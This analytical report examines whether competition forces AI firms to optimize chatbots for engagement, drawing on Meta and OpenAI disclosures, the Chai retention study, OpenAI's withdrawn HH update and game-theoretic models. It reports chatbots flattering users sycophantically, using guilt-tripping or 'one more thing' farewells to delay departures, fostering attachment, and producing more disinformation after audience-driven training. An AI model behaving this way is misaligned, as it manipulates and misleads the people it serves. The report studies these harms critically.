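# Does competition force AI firms to maximize engagement?

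## Attention, engagement and the case that restraint loses

Social networks, video apps and many chatbots are free to most of their users. The firms behind them sell advertising, so they earn more when people spend longer with the product. Generative AI models, which produce text, images, video or conversation on request, give these firms a new way to increase that time, because a firm can train a model, or choose among versions of it, to keep people using it. Some designs that keep people using a product are bad for them. Restraint here means forgoing a design that would raise use because the firm or others think it harms users. The question is whether a firm that practices restraint loses users and revenue to rivals that don't.

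### How attention becomes money

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is the clearest case. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $60.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026, $59.4 billion of it from advertising. It showed 14% more ads than a year earlier, at an average price 12% higher, and together these increases account for the whole rise in ad revenue. A firm can show more ads by attracting more users, keeping them longer, or showing them more ads per minute. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Susan Li, named two drivers of revenue: "our ability to deliver engaging experiences for our community" and the firm's effectiveness at making money from that engagement.

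Subscribers on a flat fee pay the same however much they use the product, but heavier use takes more computing power. The firm mainly needs them to renew. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) argues that people will keep subscribing long term if the chatbot really helps them, and that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked".

But OpenAI now sells advertising too. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's ad sales were running at a rate of $1 billion a year less than 200 days after the ads launched. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), that rate had reached $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday spike. This is still tiny next to Meta's ad sales, but it gives OpenAI a second reason to care how long people stay. *Claude is a space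 to think*, from Claude's maker Anthropic, argues against ads in a chatbot because even ads that don't affect the answers would create an incentive to maximize time spent and return visits.

Investors add to the pressure, because a share price depends on expected growth and use is an early sign of growth. Meta publishes its number of daily users (3.6 billion in June 2026) alongside its revenue, and warns shareholders that its results depend on its ability to keep or increase "users and engagement levels". Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that the company's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading in October, on the day it disclosed that a $10 billion youth-safety settlement had cut deeply into profit. The rise is weaker evidence of investor pressure than it seems, because Meta had announced the settlement in August and investors were also reacting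 to revenue above forecasts and to new AI tools.

In this report, engagement means measured use of a product: time spent, messages sent, days returned. Retention is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. The choice of measure matters because a chatbot that settles a question in two minutes scores badly on time spent but may score very well on retention. OpenAI says it does not measure success by time spent, but it does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

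Firms usually find out what raises these numbers through A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to random groups of users and compare their behavior. The gain from any one change can be tiny. Li said the largest single ranking improvement yet on Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%. With 2 billion people opening Instagram every day, that is at least 3 million extra sessions daily. Such gains add up. Total time on Instagram grew by a double-digit percentage in a year, which Meta credits largely to better recommendations.

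### What generative models change

A conventional feed selects from what people have already posted, while a generative model can make an item for one person at the moment of use. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in July 2026 that the firm's image and video models would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to the posts of friends and creators. When a firm trains or selects a generative model to raise engagement, the result is engagement-optimized generation.

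Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compared a platform that selects from a vast number of posts to a party host who bioengineers potato chips so that guests eat as many as possible. They thought the comparison was a stretch for any real party, but it almost literally describes a firm that generates its own content.

Chatbots can also talk to users, which changes more than the supply of content does. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) attributes long sessions to features such as limitless topics of conversation. It also describes chatbots that play on attachment and guilt by appearing to care about a relationship with the user. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) looks at companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. Their messages claim closeness from the start, encourage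 the user to confide, and express concern after an absence. One app, Linky, sends dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive.

People also say goodbye to chatbots, which they don't do with a feed. This gives a chatbot's designer advance notice that a user is about to leave and a chance to try to keep them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in between 12% and 23% of conversations across three sets, and the share was higher in long conversations.

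### More use, better off or worse off

Higher engagement is unobjectionable when people use a product more because it helps them. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT to explain a set of lab results, learn what to ask the doctor, and come back a month later with the next set.

Engagement can also rise at the user's expense, as when a chatbot delays a user's goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. In the control group, the chatbot wished them a calm day, and they stayed another 16 seconds on average. In another group, it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went. Those people stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages, compared with 0.2 in the control group. Guilt-tripping and clingy replies also worked, though less well. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, while enjoyment explained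 none of it. The researchers read 250 of the prolonged conversations and found that three quarters of the users had said again that they wanted to leave.

The experiment used paid participants who were meeting a chatbot for the first time, so it can't show how such tactics affect use over months. Commercial apps do use the tactics, though. Across five companion apps, De Freitas and colleagues found them in 37% of replies to a goodbye, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. A sixth app, the wellness product Flourish, never used them. This variation suggests that any competitive pressure to use the tactics still leaves firms considerable choice.

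One reason firms don't keep the good kind of engagement and drop the bad is that the two look alike in the data. Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with two selves. After each item, an impulsive self continues to the next with probability *p*, whether or not the user still wants anything from the session. If the impulse doesn't strike, a deliberate self decides, and after each item it wants more with probability *q*. An average session therefore contains 1/(1 − *q*) items that the deliberate self wanted and *p*/(1 − *p*) that it did not.

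Suppose a wanted item is worth 1.5 to the user, an unwanted one is worth nothing, and the time spent on either is worth 1. With *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5, the user sees ten wanted items and one unwanted, for a net gain of 15 − 11 = 4. The platform can lengthen the session to 14 items in either of two ways. If it offers better material, so that 13 of the items are wanted, the user's gain rises to 5.5. If it strengthens the impulse instead (*p* = 0.8), four items are unwanted and the gain falls to 1. If the platform raises *p* to 0.9, the average visit becomes a net loss of 4. The deliberate self, which also decides whether to open the app, then stops opening it, and engagement drops to nothing after climbing steadily. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey".

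Real figures are ambiguous in the same way. Meta says that 60% more people use its assistant each day than before it rebuilt the product around a newer model. The obvious explanation is that the assistant improved, but the number alone doesn't establish that.

### The argument in five premises

The fear that restraint loses has a close relative in antitrust writing. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* describes "toxic competition", in which rivals race to exploit users because exploitation is what pays. Its main example is advertising based on tracking people's behavior. Firms that forgo it while competitors use it earn around 70% less, by the UK competition authority's estimate. That figure concerns tracking, so it says little about how much a chatbot maker would lose by dropping a manipulative goodbye. The reasoning carries over, however, and for engagement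 it needs five premises:

1. Optimizing a product for engagement does raise engagement.
2. The gain comes partly from rivals.
3. Engagement becomes revenue.
4. Loyalty or trust does not make up the restrained firm's loss.
5. Rivals will not restrain themselves too.

Any of these five can fail while the others hold. The first fails if the optimized product drives people to quit, as in the cold-turkey case. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps have very long sessions and high long-run churn.

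The second premise concerns what economists call business stealing, which means gaining use that would otherwise have gone to a rival, without enlarging the total. If a chatbot's extra hour comes out of its users' sleep, a restrained competitor misses a chance to grow but keeps the use it had. It loses use only if the hour comes out of its own product. Evans (2013), in *Attention Rivalry Among Online Platforms*, argues that very different services compete for the same attention, so the rival that loses time need not be another chatbot. Business stealing is easier when people multi-home, or use several competing services at once, because they can shift ten minutes a day from one app to another without deciding to switch. Under single-homing, where each person uses only one service, a rival has to persuade them to switch entirely. Later sections present formal models of this rivalry for time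 and of users who overlook the harm.

Whether the third premise holds depends on how firms charge. It holds almost by definition for Meta and much less well for a chatbot on a flat monthly fee. There is some direct evidence against the fourth. In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells raised people's stated intention to quit the app and to speak badly of it. Stated intentions are a poor guide to what people do, but a firm that avoids such tactics might well regain over a year the engagement it gives up in the short term.

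The fifth premise fails when competitors agree to hold back or when the law binds them all. Meta's youth-safety settlement slightly resembles such an arrangement. Meta will pay about $18 billion over ten years, but Gerut reports that the sum depends on cooperation from TikTok and YouTube.

Even if all five premises hold, restraint might cost a firm only 1% of its revenue, a loss many firms accept for all sorts of reasons. Competition *forces* a firm to maximize engagement only if the loss from restraint is large enough to threaten its place in the market or its access to capital.

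### Two games

Whether rivals will hold back depends on what each gains by defecting, and game theory has two standard models for this. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if neither had. In the assurance game, or stag hunt, a player does better by defecting only if the other defects. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare each if they hunt alone, so a hunter who expects the others to go after hares does better to hunt hares too.

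The table applies both games to two firms that choose between restraint and optimizing for engagement. Higher numbers are better for the firm in the first column, and the rival faces the same payoffs.

| This firm | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 3 | 3 |
| Optimizes | Restrains | 4 | 2 |
| Restrains | Optimizes | 0 | 0 |
| Optimizes | Optimizes | 1 | 1 |

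Only the second row differs. If a firm earns more by optimizing while its rival restrains than it would if both restrained, a promise of mutual restraint is worthless on its own, because each firm would rather break it. If the firm earns less that way, perhaps because users resent it, then both firms restraining is a stable outcome, and so is both optimizing. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a firm should restrain if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to restrain.

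The table leaves out a third possibility. If premise four is false by a wide enough margin, restraint is the better strategy even against a rival that optimizes for engagement, so there is no dilemma.

### The view that users can leave

Competition normally protects people because firms keep quality up for fear of losing customers to rivals. The Institute for New Economic Thinking grants that this is the usual pattern. It cites the American court in the Google search case, which called the addition of generative AI to search engines "perhaps the clearest example of competition advancing quality". On this view, a clingy chatbot is a bad product and will lose its users to a rival.

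Belleflamme argues in *“Enshittification”, Explained* that a platform's owner can lose by exploiting users, because the platform's value depends on how many people use it. Users who feel exploited leave, the network shrinks, and the owner has less to extract. Belleflamme expects lasting decay where a near-monopoly has made leaving hard, which suggests that more competition would help, but also finds decay under very fierce competition. In China's food-delivery wars, Meituan, Ele.me and JD.com spent billions on discounts that pleased customers at first but squeezed merchants, cut into riders' pay and eroded the firms' own profits.

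The risk of losing users restrains a firm only if users foresee the harm and have a better alternative. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the user's deliberate self foresees the harm and leaves, but many real users may not.

The same model also complicates the case for blaming competition. Its only platform aims solely to make users happy, yet it still serves too many chips because it mistakes what people do for what they want. No rival forces a firm in that position to make this mistake, and the firm could stop without waiting for anyone else.

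## How generative models are optimized for engagement, and what it gains

The argument that firms lose by showing restraint assumes that optimizing a product for engagement works. With generative models it usually does, at least for a while, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the signal the firm optimizes for. A signal may favor replies that people find useful, or it may favor flattery and replies that make it awkward to leave. A firm that looks only at its usage figures may not know which kind of reply its signal favors.

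### Ratings

A language model first learns to continue text, and its maker then trains it to behave like an assistant. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one. The firm uses these judgments to train a reward model, which learns to give higher scores to the replies people prefer. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is modeled as 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives 73%. The chatbot then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

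Paid contractors can compare responses, but a chatbot with millions of users gets thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings almost for free. The trouble is that people like to be agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabeled versions of the same model: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that raised objections. Asked which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the one that agreed, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the rest to say that it gave the most useful advice.

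A reward model trained on those choices would learn to score agreement highly, regardless of the firm's written policy on flattery. The tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests is called sycophancy. Still, 45% of the participants preferred one of the other two versions, so a chatbot that doesn't flatter would still have customers.

### Retention

Most users never rate a chatbot's replies, but a company can see whether they write another message. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that used this kind of signal at Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The chatbot was GPT-J, a small open model that Chai had trained further on novels. Chai took 50 million partial conversations from its logs and labeled the final chatbot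 reply in each by what the user did next. One label counted a reply as engaging if the user kept writing, and another counted it as engaging unless the user pressed the button that asks for a different reply. Chai then trained reward models to predict these labels.

Chai left the chatbot itself unchanged. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies, and the user saw the one that the reward model scored highest. This method is called best-of-*n* selection.

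A made-up example shows how such a system can produce flattery that nobody asked for. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies are useful and a tenth are flattering, independently of each other. After a reply that is neither, 40% of users return the next day. A useful reply raises that by 6 percentage points and a flattering one by 2. A reward model trained on the logs learns both patterns without labels for usefulness or flattery, because both predict return visits. The firm then sends whichever of *n* replies has the highest predicted chance of a return visit.

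| Replies to choose from | Useful replies sent | Flattering replies sent | Users who return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 94% | 21% | 46.0% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 56% | 47.1% |

Nearly all of the gain from having four replies to choose from instead of one comes from usefulness. Among sixteen replies, several are almost always useful, so the choice between them depends on flattery. About two thirds of the last rise in return visits comes from flattery, and most of the replies that users see now flatter them. If the firm watches only the last column, it sees steady improvement. Reinforcement learning on the same scores would shift replies in the same direction, but it would change the chatbot itself, so the firm would not have to pay for discarded replies.

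Chai's reward models predicted what users did within a conversation, because retention after a month takes that long to measure. The company measured retention separately by assigning new users to one of three reward models or to the plain chatbot, with about 10,000 users in each group, and following them for 30 days. The table gives the changes relative to the plain chatbot.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
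|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 of every 100 users of the plain chatbot were still using it on day 30, 13 would have stayed with the best reward model. The advantage also grew over the month, so it was more than a novelty effect.

The label that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. On these figures, a firm that refuses to train for longer conversations but still filters out replies that users reject would gain 25% in retention instead of 30%. With margins of error of 4.5 points on each figure, that difference could easily be chance. Filtering out rejected replies may still favor flattery, since users can be as reluctant to reject it as they are to reject good writing. But Chai could have achieved most of its gain in retention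 without rewarding the chatbot for keeping people talking.

Gains today may be smaller than the paper reports. GPT-J was a weak model even in 2023, so a filter had plenty of bad replies to remove. The evidence also comes from the company's own staff, and their paper leaves some numbers blank. Its headline figure, conversations up to 70% longer, appears in none of its tables. Two other results bear on competition. A tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, which favors firms that already have many users. A reward model trained to predict top star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error, so users' behavior was a far better guide to engagement than their ratings.

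### Clicks

Advertising offers an even simpler signal, because a person who sees an ad either clicks on it or doesn't. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used clicks to train the model behind a Meta tool that rewrites advertisers' text. Advertisers had long tested several texts for the same ad, with the same picture and target audience, which yielded pairs of texts in which one had drawn more clicks per view. The Meta team trained a reward model on these pairs, much as others do with human comparisons, but each pair reflected how thousands of Facebook users had responded to each text.

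They then used reinforcement learning to make the text model maximize

score − *β* × drift − *α* × length.

Drift measures how far the model's output differs from that of the original model, and the weights *β* and *α* set the strength of the penalties for drift and length. Without such penalties, a model can learn to produce odd or very long texts that the reward model scores too highly.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either the new model or an older one that had learned only to imitate well-written ads. The new model raised the share of views that led to a click from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. The extra clicks came from the same number of views.

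This experiment is the best evidence that training on an engagement signal works on a real audience over more than a month. But it compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either improves on text written by people. Advertisers also chose which texts to run, so they could discard anything embarrassing. The experiment counted clicks, views and ads, but didn't measure whether the text became less honest.

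El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied honesty directly, but mostly with a simulated audience. They trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated 20 people who read competing messages, commented on them and picked a favorite. One method trained the models to imitate the winning messages, and a second also trained them to predict the readers' comments. Each trained model then competed against the same model without this training, which is a fair stand-in for a restrained rival.

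On social media posts, the best version of Qwen won 57.5% of these contests. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, despite instructions to stay truthful. Llama won about 52.5%, and its disinformation rate fell from 7.8% to between 5.5% and 6.6%, depending on the method. Across all the tasks, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, usually by less than two percentage points.

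Optimizing for an audience often made the models less honest, but it isn't clear that dishonesty helped them win. When Qwen learned to write sales pitches by imitating winning ones, misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% while its win rate barely changed. The paper's abstract makes sales and deception look more closely linked than they are, because it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing from a different training run.

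El and Zou checked one result on real people. In 925 comparisons of sales texts, participants favored the trained version of Llama 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated figure. This gives some support for using simulated shoppers, but little evidence that simulated social media readers behave like real ones, because the simulated readers never scroll past a post, get bored or come back the next day.

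### How OpenAI chose HH

A firm can also optimize for engagement by building several models and keeping the one that does best with users. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the episode in the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, using interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

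In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Some staff objected because they were used to judging their work by whether it impressed people. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure. Engineers made many versions of a ChatGPT update, each built slightly differently, and ran A/B tests on some users with the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

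HH still had to pass what OpenAI called a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team said HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going, and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI had recently said ChatGPT should avoid sycophancy, but it hadn't finished building a test for it. Anthropic had had one since 2022. Without a test, the team had only its own judgment to weigh against the numbers in HH's favor. OpenAI released HH on Friday, April 25.

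OpenAI released HH, a version of ChatGPT, because users approved of it, but users complained right away that it praised them excessively. One user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and HH saw potential in the plan. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Its teams found that HH flattered users because its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

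The A/B tests missed what the public saw in a weekend, perhaps partly because the loudest users aren't typical. Another reason is probably that an A/B test records each person's reaction separately. Someone may well enjoy being told that their idea is brilliant until they see screenshots showing that everyone else gets the same praise.

The reversal shows that public embarrassment can quickly outweigh good engagement figures. But OpenAI went back only to a March version called GG, which Sam Altman, its chief executive, soon conceded was also too sycophantic. The company kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. Users had good reason to want those improvements, so restraint was harder for a reason unrelated to engagement.

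Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report how large HH's lead in daily user returns was, and nothing in their account suggests that a rival's move forced OpenAI to release HH. OpenAI could have released one of its other candidates.

### Code Orange

The role of competition is much clearer in what happened next. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. There were strong reasons for the change. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. But some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend.

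In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. That month, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and would make ChatGPT more personable again. Customers could now choose a personality for it, such as "friendly" or "quirky".

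OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company wants to help users reach their goals, and that it tracks whether people return because this shows whether ChatGPT is useful to them. HH doesn't fit this account well, because people returned to it more often even though OpenAI soon judged it to be a mistake.

Code Orange is strong evidence that the person running ChatGPT believed a safer design was losing it users, but weaker evidence that he was right, since rivals' products were improving at the same time. A firm can also meet the target of 5% more daily users by making its chatbot either friendlier or more capable. When Altman raised the alarm to "code red" in December, he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to put off other projects. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move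 In* (2025) reported that advertising was one of them. Competition had, for the moment, pushed OpenAI to delay the business that profits most directly from attention.

### How much flattery is worth

Since OpenAI's numbers aren't public, the best estimates of what sycophancy gains come from academic experiments. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how common sycophancy is. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had decided that they were. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

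In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The chatbot endorsed the behavior of half the participants and disapproved of the behavior of the rest. Those who were endorsed rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 9% better and said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. An experiment with 804 people who read a single reply to an imaginary conflict found the same 13% increase in willingness to use the chatbot again.

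This figure probably exaggerates what a restrained firm would lose. Cheng and colleagues compared the flattering chatbot with one set up to disapprove of the user, which few companies would want to sell. They had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The 13% is also based on intentions stated after one conversation. People who have just heard that they were right about a quarrel are in a good mood, and may not act on those intentions later.

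### Goodbyes that work

De Freitas and colleagues' study of how apps reply to farewells has the advantage of measuring behavior, since the researchers timed how long people stayed. To find out what real apps do, they had GPT-4o play a user for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. The most common manipulative tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. These replies appeared after only a short chat, so they can't depend on a long relationship with the user.

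It is less clear whether anyone designed the manipulative farewells. A company could write them into a chatbot's instructions, but training with a reward model that favors longer conversations could also produce them. Chai is slight evidence against the second explanation, because it had published a method for rewarding continued conversation yet had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that used them.

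In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues tested the most effective tactic, promising users one more thing before they left, on 1,160 people chosen to resemble the American population. It worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one.

The promise of one more thing also didn't make people more likely to say they would quit the app. Another 1,137 people read the various farewells and rated how likely they would be to quit on a 100-point scale. The promise scored 43 and a neutral goodbye scored 46, while a chatbot that grabbed the user's arm scored 74 and one that begged the user to stay scored 70. The finding that manipulative farewells make people want to leave an app therefore holds for the crude ones, but not for this subtler one. A firm that ran A/B tests on both time spent and complaints would end up with the subtle one, and could not rely on users' resentment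 to make restraint profitable.

The gain is modest, however. The researchers allowed at most ten extra minutes, and most people used far less. People can spend another minute and a half in this app without leaving a rival's.

### When the novelty wears off

Longer experiments suggest that some of the appeal fades. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which includes humor, claims to have feelings and signs of personal interest in the user. They used five settings, from cold and formal (−1) to very warm (+1).

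In the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warmer versions and grown to like the colder ones. They found both equally helpful throughout. A firm that trains on reactions to first conversations, or runs a short A/B test, will therefore overestimate how much its users want a chatbot that acts like a friend.

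Moderately warm versions scored highest, and the warmest put some people off. If users in the market have the same preference, competition would push chatbots to be fairly friendly but no friendlier, because a warmer rival would lose appeal. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 sat at 0.28 on the warmth dial.

But people who talked to the warmer versions became more attached, even as their enjoyment declined. They reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more inclined to seek out AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the way people can keep wanting something they like less and less. Wanting may matter more to a firm than liking, but the experiment can't settle this because participants had agreed to turn up every weekday whether they wanted to or not.

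A chatbot's agreement may keep its appeal better than its warmth does. In their main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks and twelve conversations. People felt better understood by the sycophantic version than by the neutral one from the start, and the gap widened. By the end, users of the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.5 against 5.7 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with them. This experiment had the neutral comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked, but its effects were small. Participants were also paid to finish, and about 84% of those assigned a chatbot did, with no significant difference between versions.

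None of these chatbot experiments lasted longer than about a month. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, another companion app, over about a year. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first questionnaire, 439 answered the second, and 108 of those, about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots altogether. The true share who quit could well be higher, since people who have lost interest in chatbots have less reason to answer questions about them. The survey links sustained companionship to lower well-being through less contact with other people. Because it didn't assign users to different chatbot designs, it can't show whether a more restrained chatbot would have kept more or fewer of them.

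## Why a restrained firm loses attention when users divide their time

The experiments at Chai and Meta didn't show whether the extra engagement came at the expense of rivals. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) presents an economic model of firms that compete for the same user's time. In the model, competition can make services worse for users, and a restrained firm loses some of its users' time but never all of it.

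### The model

One user can divide time among several free services, and each firm's revenue grows with the attention, *a*, that the user gives it. Each firm also chooses how addictive to make its service. Addictiveness, *d*, here means a design choice that lowers the value of joining a service but makes the user want to spend more time on it. One of Ichihashi and Kim's examples is the loot box, a random virtual prize in a video game, which can prolong play even though many players dislike it.

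The user gets utility *u*(*a*, *d*) from each service, where *a* is the attention they give it and *d* is how addictive it is. Utility rises with attention, but with diminishing returns. For the same amount of attention, a more addictive service gives less total utility, but an extra minute on it adds more. The user would therefore rather join a less addictive service, but if they join both kinds, they spend more time on the more addictive one.

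Habits can work this way if people judge each session against what they are used to and get used to an addictive service faster. They then need more time to get the same satisfaction. In this version of the model, a far-sighted self decides which services to join and a short-sighted self decides how long to stay, much like the two selves in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

The user has at most *A* units of attention to spend across all services. Attention may also have a cost, *C*, such as lost sleep or work. The game then runs in this order:

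1. All firms choose their addictiveness at the same time, and the user sees the choices.
2. The user decides which services to join. Joining none is worth zero.
3. The user divides attention among the services joined.

Each firm wants to be as addictive as it can without losing the user. In equilibrium, all *K* firms therefore choose the level of *d* at which the user is indifferent between keeping every service and dropping one:

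*K* · *u*(*A*ₖ/*K*, *d*) − *C*(*A*ₖ) = (*K* − 1) · *u*(*A*ₖ₋₁/(*K* − 1), *d*) − *C*(*A*ₖ₋₁)

Here *A*ₖ is the total attention the user would choose to spend on *K* services, and *A*ₖ₋₁ is the total on one fewer. With two or more firms, this level of addictiveness is always above zero. If every firm chose zero, the user would strictly prefer to keep them all, because diminishing returns make variety worthwhile. Any one firm could then become slightly more addictive and take time from the others without losing the user.

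### A worked example

Take *u* = 1 − e^(−(*a* − *d*)), a function that Ichihashi and Kim use for illustration, with no cost of attention and *A* = 1. We can think of 1 as the user's whole evening. The first *d* units of attention only bring utility up to zero, so the more addictive a service is, the more time the user must spend on it to reach that point.

A monopolist gets the whole evening whatever it does, so it gains nothing from addictiveness. It sets *d* = 0, and the user gets 1 − e^(−1) = 0.632. (Ichihashi and Kim assume that a monopolist with nothing to gain does what is best for the user. If addictiveness cost even a little to produce, the monopolist would choose zero anyway.)

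With two firms, the user must be indifferent between half an evening on each service and a whole evening on one:

2(1 − e^(*d* − 1/2)) = 1 − e^(*d* − 1)

e^*d* = 1/(2e^(−1/2) − e^(−1)) = 1.183

So *d* ≈ 0.168, and the user gets 1 − e^(0.168 − 1) = 0.565. The user is worse off with two services than with one. The firms haven't gained from being addictive either, because each would still have had half the evening if both had stayed at zero.

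The following calculation uses Ichihashi and Kim's model, but their paper doesn't analyze a firm that commits to restraint while its rival optimizes. If one firm holds its addictiveness at 0 and its rival's is *d*, the user divides the evening so that the last minute is worth the same on both services. The restrained firm gets (1 − *d*)/2 of the evening and its rival gets (1 + *d*)/2. If the rival stays at 0.168, the restrained firm keeps 42% of the evening.

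The rival can do better, though. The user now gets 0.681 from the two services together and would get only 0.632 from the restrained one alone, so the rival can become more addictive before the user drops it. Its best reply is the *d* that uses up this slack:

2 − 2e^(−(1 − *d*)/2) = 1 − e^(−1)

(1 − *d*)/2 = −ln((1 + e^(−1))/2) = 0.380

This gives *d* ≈ 0.240 and leaves the restrained firm with 38% of the evening.

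| Situation | Addictiveness | Split of attention | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 0 | 100% | 0.632 |
| Two firms, both restrained | 0 and 0 | 50% / 50% | 0.787 |
| Two firms, both optimizing | 0.168 and 0.168 | 50% / 50% | 0.565 |
| One restrained, rival doesn't react | 0 and 0.168 | 42% / 58% | 0.681 |
| One restrained, rival reacts | 0 and 0.240 | 38% / 62% | 0.632 |

The restrained firm loses about a quarter of its attention but survives. It would survive with other numbers too, because in this model the user always joins a service with no addictiveness. The user gains a little from the firm's restraint (0.632 instead of 0.565) but could have gained much more if the rival hadn't responded by becoming more addictive.

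The rival's best reply also depends on the rival believing the promise. At 0.240, the user is about to leave the rival. If the restrained firm broke its promise by moving from 0 to just 0.01, the user would drop the rival and spend the whole evening with the restrained firm, so a rival that doubted the promise would have to be more careful. In this example, making the restraint more credible makes it safer for the rival to exploit users.

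Each firm gets half the evening whether both restrain or both optimize, so these payoffs aren't quite the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. The user would gain a lot if both firms agreed to restrain themselves, but the firms have no financial reason to agree.

A restrained firm loses the largest share of its attention when it has only one rival, at least with this utility function. With three identical firms, equilibrium addictiveness falls to about 0.066, because each service is easier to give up, and the user's utility is 0.705, higher than under monopoly. If one of the three restrains itself and the others react, its share of the evening falls from 33% to 28%, a loss of about 15%, compared with 24% when there are two firms. These figures are also calculated from the model, but they give some reason to expect a restrained firm to lose less attention in a market with many similar chatbots.

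### When competition helps

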